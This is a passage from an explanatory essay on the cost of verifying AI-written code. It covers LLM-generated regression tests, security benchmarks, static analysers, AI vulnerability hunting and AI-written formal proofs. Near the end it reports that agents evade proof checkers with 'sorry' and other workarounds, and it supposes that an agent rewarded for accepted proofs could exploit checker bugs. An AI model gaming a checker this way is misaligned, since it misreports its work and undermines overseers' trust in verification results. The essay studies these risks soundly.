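Many test generators encourage this by repairing or discarding any test that fails on the current code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the effect on 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They planted small faults in the code and kept the ones that the project's own tests missed but another test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty versions without seeing the correct versions.

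Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. The rest either passed on both versions or failed on both. Of the tests that required a fault, 83% to 91% still did so at the end of the project history studied. Each of these will fail when someone corrects the code, and that person will have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. Generating such tests saves time now but makes later changes take longer to check.

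Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had AI models write both the code and the tests for short Python tasks. They left out the 59% of faulty programs whose faults were easiest to trigger, and kept only the hardest remaining fault for each model and task, 6,066 in all. The test suites triggered about a third of these faults, meaning at least one input made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, but they detected only 1% to 2%. In most cases where a test triggered a fault, the model had therefore found a revealing input but written a wrong or inadequate check for the result.

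### Tests written from the specification

Hiding the code and having the model write its tests from the specification alone helps. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tested this with five models on faulty AI-written programs, again leaving out the easiest faults. Tests that a model wrote after producing the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone caught 25%. Average line coverage was between 95% and 99% in both cases, so it would not have revealed the difference.

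Asking the models to reason step by step or double-check their tests did not make up for having seen the code. Even deliberately vague task descriptions alone worked better than full descriptions with the code. Separating the two jobs takes little extra work, so there is little reason not to do it, but the tests still missed three quarters of these faults.

Hamidi and colleagues tested a narrower version of the idea. They kept the inputs that had triggered a fault, hid the code, and asked a model to work out the expected results from the task description. Fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. The gains appeared only in suites selected for their mutation score, and it remains unclear why.

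*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for ten real bugs in a Java library. Five models wrote oracles from plain-language requirements that agreed more closely with the requirements than with the code under test. But the researchers wrote each requirement after comparing the buggy code with the fix, so it described the behaviour that mattered, which a specification written before the work starts may not mention.

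These experiments used small or older models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. Models already write much better tests when someone tells them what went wrong. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests that models wrote with access to a bug's description and its fix caught 20 of 29 known Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. Such tests help prevent old bugs from returning, but somebody has to find the bugs first.

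Even a perfect test writer can only check what the specification settles. From the shop's rule, it could catch the overcharge at exactly €100, but it couldn't determine how to round €135.495. The shop has to decide that, and longer tasks usually involve more such decisions. If a 40-hour task requires 40 times as many decisions as a one-hour task, and each takes a person the same time, the human time needed to specify the tests stays a constant share of the task's length, however quickly AI writes them.

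## How many security flaws do automated tools catch?

A program can do everything its users ask and still let an attacker read its data. Tests for a feature seldom catch this kind of flaw because they check what the program should do, not what it should prevent. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, come with rules about dangerous code that apply to any program, so a team can scan the code from a long task without first writing a specification for it.

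### Following data through code

*Injection* is a common flaw in which text from outside a program becomes part of a command. Suppose the shop's website lets customers search their orders by product name, and the program inserts whatever the customer types into a database query. This works for a customer who types "lamp". But nothing in the query marks which part the customer typed, so someone who knows the query language could type text that changes what the query does.

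A static analyser finds the flaw by tracing the customer's text:

1. It treats the search box as a *source*, a place where untrusted data enters the program.
2. It follows the data from line to line. The text goes into a variable and then into a function that builds the query, so the analyser marks the finished query as untrusted too.
3. It looks for a step that makes the data safe. The usual one here is a query with a placeholder, which keeps the customer's text separate from the command.
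4. If untrusted data reaches a *sink*, here the line that runs the query, without such a step, the analyser raises an alert.

This technique is called dataflow analysis. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that it was the most common approach.

Any analyser must miss some flaws, raise some false alarms, or sometimes give no answer. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. Suppose the shop's unsafe query runs only if a long calculation finishes. An analyser that was always right about such flaws could also tell whether any calculation finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem extends his result to every question about what programs do, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

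The choice arises whenever an analyser can no longer trace the data. If the shop wrote its own function for cleaning up search terms, the analyser may be unable to determine whether that function works. Treating the cleaned text as dangerous causes a false alarm if the function works, and treating it as safe misses the flaw if it doesn't. Tools tuned heavily to avoid false alarms can miss almost all flaws. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) tested an analyser on incomplete code and found that every null-pointer error it reported was real, but that it reported only about 1.4% of such errors.

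### How often AI-written code is insecure

Claude Fable 5.2 wrote working code for 64.8% of the tasks in a November 2026 test, but code that was both working and secure for only 36.9%. The figures come from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. Endor Labs sells code-scanning products, so it benefits from bad news about AI-written code, but it judged security with hidden tests from SusVibes rather than its own scanner. SusVibes is an academic benchmark built from real security fixes (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*).

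Each of the 186 original SusVibes tasks involves a feature that a programmer wrote with a security flaw, which someone later repaired. An AI model removes the feature from the code and writes a request for it that doesn't mention the flaw. An agent then writes the feature again. Its version has to pass the project's functional tests, and then security tests based on those that came with the repair. The projects average 236,000 lines, and the reference solutions average 175.

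*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives Endor Labs' results for several earlier models. The table lists them after the best working rate from the original paper, which used a slightly different set of tasks.

| Agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
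| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

The secure share has doubled since the original paper, but a team that merged every solution that passed the functional tests would still accept a security flaw more than half the time. In one task, the secure version differs from a flawed one only in the order of two lines, and Haynes reports that both pass the functional tests. The Fable 5.2 figures are hard to compare with the table because Endor Labs removed 63 solutions in which the model had recalled the actual fix from its training data.

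The tasks in SusVibes are also unusually risky. It includes only features that programmers first wrote with a security flaw, so those programmers would have scored zero on security. The results therefore don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, or that more than half of ordinary AI-written changes contain a flaw.

Other benchmarks give different rates. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) has 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, and the best of six frontier agents wrote working and secure code for only 25% of them. BaxBench's tasks involve writing a complete web backend, the server side of a web application. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), attacks succeed against around half of the backends that work. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, and 94.2% of its solutions worked,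 while 86.7% both worked and were secure. These rates seem to depend at least as much on the choice of tasks as on the choice of model.

Asking a model for secure code helps a little. In the Sonnet 5.5 experiment, a general security instruction raised the share of secure solutions from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of flaw to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

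Agents may introduce security flaws more often as tasks lengthen. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents in projects whose existing code was either secure or insecure. On C and C++ tasks, all five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. As a long task proceeds, the agent writes more of the surrounding code itself, so an early flaw could make later ones more likely, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

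Some widely quoted flaw rates for AI-written code rely on static analysers. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot write 1,689 programs for risky situations and found about 40% vulnerable, mostly using the analyser CodeQL. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found a flaw in roughly 44% of AI coding tasks, hardly better than the year before. It reports a 68% pass rate for the best model, GPT-5.5. Veracode sells a static analyser and used it to identify insecure code in the previous year's report. A rate measured this way includes the analyser's false alarms and leaves out the flaws it missed.

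### How many known flaws analysers find

Analysers did poorly in the largest recent test on real flaws. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) took 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects, half from just before a security fix and half from just after. They ran three widely used analysers, CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep, and counted a snapshot as flagged if a tool raised at least one relevant alert in the files that the fix changed.

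| Analyser | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Except for the 2024 release of Infer, the tools flagged fixed code about as often as vulnerable code. The 2026 release of CodeQL left 15,597 snapshots unflagged, and 50.1% of those were vulnerable. Since half of all the snapshots were vulnerable, a developer could learn nothing from a clean scan about whether the code had this particular flaw. CodeQL's recall nearly tripled between 2021 and 2026, but only because it raised more alerts of every kind.

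This test can penalize a tool unfairly, because an alert on fixed code may point to a different, real flaw, so 21.3% isn't strictly a false-alarm rate. But the recall figures are too high for a similar reason, since an alert on the unfixed code can count as a success even if it has nothing to do with the flaw that was fixed. In HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, a 2024 release of CodeQL flagged the same line before and after a fix that dealt with something else, and the first alert still counted as a success. When Tang and colleagues examined the cases where scores had dropped most, only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts and 2 of 620 Infer alerts involved a line that the fix had changed.

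A clean report can also mean that the analyser failed to read the code. Semgrep had parsing problems or timeouts in 79% of cases, although every run reported success. In some CodeQL runs, two queries used up a 12-hour time limit, so machine time can also become a problem on large projects.

Earlier studies found that tools caught a larger share of flaws. In Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), individual analysers missed 47% to 80% of the vulnerabilities in real C programs. Combining tools cut this to between 30% and 69%, while the share of functions flagged rose by 15 percentage points. In a Java study that Tang and colleagues cite, seven tools together still missed 70.9% of vulnerabilities.

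Combining tools has limited benefit because they look for many of the same flaws. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* found that analysers repeatedly target a few well-known problems, such as injection and writing past the end of a block of memory. Only 11.8% of the 246 analysers were reported to have found a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Nearly all the developers tested their analysers on their own benchmarks, so recall figures from those tests are hard to compare.

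### Flaws with no dangerous line

Suppose the shop adds a page that shows an invoice when a customer enters its number. The program checks that the number contains only digits, uses a placeholder in the database query, and displays the result. An analyser that follows untrusted data reports no problem. But the program doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer, so any customer can read everyone's invoices.

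If a shop's invoice page doesn't check who owns the invoice, the flaw is called *missing authorisation*. An analyser can't infer the missing check from the data flow, because a page that shows product descriptions could have the same code and be safe. The difference is that the shop's invoices are private. Faulty business logic is similar. If the shop's refund page lets a customer claim the same refund twice, each line of code may be harmless, and only someone who knows the refund policy can tell that the result is wrong. A team can write custom rules for an analyser, such as requiring an ownership check on every invoice page, but that means writing part of the specification.

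Security consultants consider this the most dangerous gap. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* points out that security problems concentrate in code that controls permissions or moves money. When AI writes this code, there is often nobody who can explain what it was meant to do, so a reviewer has to work that out first. SRLabs recommends writing down the intended rules for such changes and adding at least one test of an action that must fail. For the shop, the test could check that the program refuses when one customer asks for another's invoice.

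### AI searches for vulnerabilities

AI agents can go further than a fixed set of rules because they can read the code, guess where a flaw might be, and run the program to check. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025.

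The searches are fairly cheap. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first on Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, which combines recall and precision into one score, with 35.58. Its run cost about $56 and took less than four hours. The modest score suggests that AI scanners still miss many flaws or raise many false alarms, though Vercel makes its own scanner and newer models have come out since.

The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities has risen sharply. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 for 2026 up to November 9, and the technology site Clubic reported that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the number for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. Epoch AI found a spike in reports from 21 major organisations. It thinks easier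 discovery is almost certainly part of the cause, but not necessarily all of it.

The best public record of what happens to AI findings comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the findings in open-source projects. By November 2, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed that 94.2% of the reviewed candidates were real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 629.

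The 94.2% is impressive next to the results for static analysers, but it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The firms also reviewed the most serious candidates first, so the other 31,590 may contain more false alarms. The figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how many flaws the models missed.

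VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, sees the project as a failure. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the dashboard's public ledger, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The ledger withholds details of a flaw until its disclosure window closes, which may explain part of the difference between 217 and Anthropic's total of 629. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the criticism with Anthropic's figures and finds that some of it is valid and some rests on a misreading.

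The backlog has grown even with the higher figure. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the totals for May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

### Who pays for triage and repair?

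Human triage, in which people confirm and rank candidate flaws, now limits the pace of this work more than finding the candidates does, according to Anthropic. In October the company said people had reviewed about 6,000 candidates in six months. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new.

Some of this work has moved to the maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to them without the outside review, in some cases because they had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic's newer OSS Scanner service offers free scans to projects that sign up. VulnCheck reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. Curl's maintainers have to check every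 report, though one project's results can't establish a general false-alarm rate.

Triage is easier when a machine can confirm a finding. Most of the published flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, which often crash a program when triggered. SRLabs recommends that nobody start work on a finding without a small input that reproduces the problem, a failing test, or an argument for how an attacker could reach the code. Trying to reproduce findings rules out many false alarms with little effort, but it doesn't show how serious a flaw is or how to repair it without breaking something else. AI can also help with repairs. The best model on Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests models on finding and patching security bugs, has an accuracy of 80%. Maintainers still have to decide whether to accept its patches.

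Cheaper detection can still lower the total cost, because verification cost includes the expected loss from flaws that nobody finds. How much it lowers that loss is uncertain. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 catalogued vulnerabilities and knows of attacks using only two of them. Perhaps the fixes came in time, or most of these flaws would never have caused harm.

Glasswing may also give too gloomy a picture of checking new code. Its models search for flaws that accumulated over decades, in projects that often depend on a few volunteers. A company that scans an agent's work before merging it can send the findings back to the agent and has no backlog to clear. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) suggests that repair can go much faster when the organisation running the search also controls the systems. However, an internal "issue"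 could be much smaller than a vulnerability in a public project, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 629 patches.

Haynes roughly estimates the cost of reviewing new code. Fable 5.1's run on the SusVibes tasks cost $672 and produced 156 working patches, of which 67 were secure. Without the hidden tests, someone would have to review all 156 to find the secure ones. Haynes assumes each review takes half an hour at $100 an hour, so reviewing them all would cost $7,800. He concludes that better models make review more expensive because they produce more working patches to read.

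On the same assumptions, computing and review together cost about $126 per secure patch for Fable 5.1 and $133 for Opus 5. The computing cost per secure patch fell by almost half from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, but the total fell by only about 5% because nearly all of it pays for a person's time. The half hour assumed for review is a guess for patches of around 175 lines. If larger patches take longer to review, cheaper computing will do little to keep the cost of checking a long task flat.

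## Can formal proof replace inspection?

Larger patches take longer to review because a reviewer has to read them. *Formal verification* can make that reading unnecessary by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Someone first writes the specification in a logical language, in which each statement has one exact meaning. A person or an AI then writes the proof, and a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean and Isabelle are widely used systems for writing and checking such proofs.

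### A proof that a function sorts

Suppose a programmer wants a function that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, and writes this specification:

for every list L, no number in sort(L) is larger than the number after it

The function starts with an empty result, takes the numbers from L one at a time, and inserts each in its place. A proof can use induction, which means showing that a rule holds at the start and that every step preserves it:

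1. The result starts out empty, so it contains no number that is larger than the next.
2. If the result is in order before a step, it is still in order afterwards. The function inserts the next number, x, just before the first number that is at least as large as x, or at the end if there isn't one. Everything before x is then smaller than x, and everything after x is at least as large.
3. The result is therefore in order after every step, including the last.

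A formal proof would break these steps into much smaller ones for the checker. But even this short version covers lists of every length, which no number of tests could do.

Unfortunately, a function that always returns an empty list also meets this specification. An empty list contains no number that is larger than the next, so the proof is trivial and the checker accepts it. The programmer forgot to require that the function keep the numbers. This is an easy mistake to make. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on an Imperial College London website, illustrates property-based testing with a sorting test that checks only the order, so the same useless function would pass it. A second requirement repairs the specification:

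for every list L and every number x, sort(L) contains x as many times as L does

Together, the two requirements allow only one result for each list.

### Why the length of the proof hardly matters

People can trust a proof checker's verdict without reading the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. A nonsensical proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine once and then use for every proof.

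A formal specification also doesn't need to be hidden from the agent writing the code. An agent that can see a test suite may write code that handles only those tests. If the checker works correctly and the specification is complete, the agent can pass only by writing a program that meets the specification.

Formal proof is the best case for keeping verification cost flat. If a generator makes errors at a steady rate, an ordinary checker must catch a larger share of them on longer tasks to keep those tasks equally safe. A valid proof rules out every error that violates the specification, whatever the task's length, so people only need to get the specification right. If the specification for a 40-hour task is as short and easy to understand as the one for a one-hour task, the time people spend per task stays flat.

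Verified software has held up well in practice. The seL4 project's page on its proofs quotes a study that tested C compilers, which turn C code into machine code, using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The testers found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler except CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. They spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in CompCert.

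### Twenty-five years of work for 8,700 lines

Before AI, such proofs took too much work for almost anyone. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The whole project, including design, programming and the development of new tools, took about 25 person-years.

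Kleppmann says the proof alone took 20 person-years. Each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a working day. At that rate, verifying the million lines that the Bun port added would take over 2,000 person-years. He estimates that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. For most software, living with the bugs cost less than proving the code correct would have.

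The original proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that cover the machine code and show that the kernel enforces its access rules.

### What AI has changed

*Vericoding* means having a language model write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, whereas a model using Lean has to write more of it. The tasks also differed between languages.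 About 63% of the Lean tasks came from a source used only for Lean, and many of those involve several functions instead of one.

The success rate on the easier task of proving that existing Dafny programs meet their specifications rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Researchers have since moved towards larger codebases. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) pairs the vericoding benchmark with Dalek Bench, where models complete and repair Lean proofs inside an existing project.

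By late 2026, AI agents were verifying widely used software. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs apply to the compiled code, which is what a computer runs. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, and took the libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines. That averages about 1.5 million lines per library, or seven times the length of the seL4 proof.

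Google DeepMind followed in November with a proof about Signal, the encrypted messaging app. According to *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote the specification with guidance from people, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean confirmed that it established the approved specification. One of the proved properties is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, while the specifications and the description of how the processor behaves take about 26,000. The announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), reports over three million lines of proof. The discrepancy hardly matters to anyone checking the result, because people have to trust the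 26,000 lines, not the proofs.

Smaller projects give a better sense of the human time involved. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, asked Claude to formalise a new theorem in financial mathematics. Claude worked almost nonstop for three weeks and produced over 100,000 lines of Isabelle, while Traytel mostly told it to keep going. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines per person-year. AI-written proofs can be needlessly long, but even if nine tenths of Claude's lines were unnecessary, the rest would have taken a person about a year at that pace.

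Traytel chose the topic partly because he knew little about it and wouldn't be tempted to check on the agent every hour. But the theorem's statement is itself complicated, and he writes that he can't discuss the mathematics. Claude could write the proof without an expert in the subject, but an expert still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

Machine time also grows with the length of the proof. After Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, the company asked the mathematician who writes the blog Xena to look at the result. He reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory and that he could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling the proof still takes far less work than reading 13 million lines.

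### Do specifications become the bottleneck?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He expected that the hard part would then be making sure people prove the properties they care about. He thought this would still be progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and he considered the risk of losing meaning in translation manageable.

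*The Specification Spectrum* is less optimistic, arguing that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer than the application and harder to write. A programmer normally works out what a program should do while writing it, but a formal specification requires many of those decisions in advance. The essay also points out that verified code has to work with unverified components such as databases and file formats.

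It describes the largest efforts so far as mostly manual work that needs careful guidance. The Anthropic and DeepMind projects have weakened that part of the argument, but not the part about specifications. Both projects concern security properties, and a library can have all of them and still calculate the wrong price. The dispute is therefore largely about how much people want to prove. Proving that a program never leaks a key takes a far shorter specification than proving that it does everything its users expect.

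de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives an example of a short specification. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem fits in three lines and covers every compression level and every file smaller than a gigabyte. But like the round-trip test for the letter encoder, it would also hold for a program that doesn't compress anything. It doesn't establish that other zlib programs can open the files either. The converted library also passed zlib's test suite, and tests like these can cover what the theorem leaves out.

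### What goes wrong in verified systems

Software can fail even when its proof is valid. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate work across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most involved false assumptions about the unverified code around the verified part, and a few were in the specifications or the verification tools. The study also looked for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none.

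The seL4 project therefore still runs tests, partly to check kernel code that the proof only assumes is correct. The Signal proof also leaves out things that the app's users depend on. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the proof does not cover group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation, or protection against side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

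Faults in the proof checker are rarer but more serious, since they could affect any proof. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released an update for a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. A malicious program could use the bug to make Lean accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Running a second, independent checker is the obvious defence, but both checkers can be fooled at once. The bug didn't affect nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs, but nanoda had a different bug, and the person who found the Lean bug showed that a single proof could exploit both. Such a proof is unlikely to arise by accident, but an AI agent rewarded for getting proofs accepted would have a reason to look for such bugs.

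Agents already use simpler tricks. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a proof they plan to fill in later. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen the models' answers for "sorry" and for other ways around the checker that they discovered during their experiments.

AI-written specifications are a bigger concern, because a proof checker can't check whether a specification describes what people wanted. Bursuc and colleagues used models to translate many of their specifications from one language to another. They used a second model to check for translations that made the task trivial, for example by replacing a requirement with "true", which every program satisfies. They then inspected a random sample by hand and still found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions. Some had lost a requirement in translation, and others had been incomplete when people first wrote them. They also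 note that specifications in earlier benchmarks sometimes repeat the program's algorithm. A proof against such a specification won't reveal mistakes in the algorithm, because the specification contains the same mistakes.

Some specification errors come to light when an AI attempts the proof. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses a type of number that includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and an honest proof attempt will fail. A failed attempt can therefore expose a specification that is too strict, but one that is too loose, like the first sorting specification, only makes the proof easier.

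One precaution is to write a few wrong programs, such as a sorting function that returns an empty list, and check that the specification excludes them. This works like mutation testing, but for the specification instead of the tests. It can show that a specification is too weak, but it can't show that the specification includes everything the user wanted.

### Mathematics as a comparison

Mathematical theorems suit formal proof well because the goal is often precise before anyone starts. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two square grids of numbers, called matrices, grows with their size. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows and columns. By 2024, mathematicians had brought the exponent down to about 2.371, and many expected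 the true answer to be 2. The proof shows that no method can beat n^2.25 by a fixed margin in the exponent.

The manuscript has 111 pages. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that someone checking the Lean version can start with a short, readable file that contains only the statement. The file defines the following:

- A program may use constants, the entries of the two grids, addition, subtraction and multiplication.
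- Each operation costs one unit.
- The output must equal the product of the two grids exactly.
- The exponent is the lower limit of the growth rates that such programs can achieve.

The theorem is that this exponent equals 9/4 for every number system that mathematicians call a field. A tool named Comparator can confirm that a Lean proof establishes exactly this statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Because the theorem gives an exact value, some mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false. For example, if the file did not require the product to be correct, a program could output anything without doing any computation, and the exponent would no longer be 9/4.

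*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof from its source files. Two separate checkers accepted the proof, so nobody needed to read its 257,771 lines to establish the theorem.

The manuscript also contains results that the Lean proof doesn't cover. Its main theorem allows division, which the Lean version leaves out, although Maier notes that this makes little difference to the exponent. The Lean proof also omits the manuscript's result on the minimum number of multiplications and divisions for grids of each size. Another consequence concerns the size of ordinary circuits that check a list for repeated entries. OpenAI had proved the main step in Lean for a different kind of network and explained the connection to circuits only in prose. Go Check Yourself then proved that connection in Lean. People still have to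 read the arguments that remain in prose.

People also read proofs to understand them. After OpenAI published the faster multiplication method in October, Shpilka (2026) wrote up the result for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Software teams may similarly need to understand a verified program when they want to change it.

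The Lean code released with a paper may not prove the paper's main theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of these 290, the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the proof was "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. In one paper OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary. Three of the papers without Lean code contained a sign error, and OpenAI withdrew them.

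When the formal statements do match the paper, they save a lot of reading. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release, from August, whose main results are expressed in twelve formal statements. Someone who wants to know what the AI proved can read those instead of 249 pages.

### How long does a specification get?

The length of a specification depends less on the length of the proof than on how many things people have to define.

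| Result | What people have to trust | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | a statement of a few lines | 13 million lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines of definitions | 43.1 million lines |
| Security of Signal's core library | about 26,000 lines | 6.5 million lines |

The second row concerns a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which the company Axiom had AI agents formalise. The figure of 43.1 million lines comes from *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики* (Самойлова, 2026). The theorem's statement is long because it has to define many unusual groups, most of which Lean's main mathematics library doesn't yet include. Xena has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded,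 since a wrongly defined group would probably have made the theorem false. Unproved conjectures can also have long statements. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of the main library.

People can reuse some of these definitions. Once experts have checked a mathematics library, later theorems can build on it. In software, the 26,000 lines behind the Signal proof include a description of how a common type of processor behaves, which proofs about other programs for that processor can reuse. Checking this description takes a lot of work but only has to be done once, so the work per task falls as teams verify more programs.

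A general safety rule doesn't have to get longer as the program does. "The program never writes past the end of a block of memory" applies unchanged to a thousand lines of code or a million. For rules like this, automated proof can keep human time per task close to flat, provided that the rule's assumptions about other software hold.

A complete specification has to describe everything the program does. The specification of seL4's behaviour had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. For a toolkit like gotree, it would have to describe every command. If the specification grows in proportion to the number of features, the human time it requires is at best a constant share of the task, as with the decisions behind a test suite. The specification could grow faster than that if people also have to specify how the features work together. *Assume-guarantee reasoning*, which proves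 each part of a program correct under stated assumptions about the other parts, can keep the individual specifications short, but somebody still has to check that they fit together.

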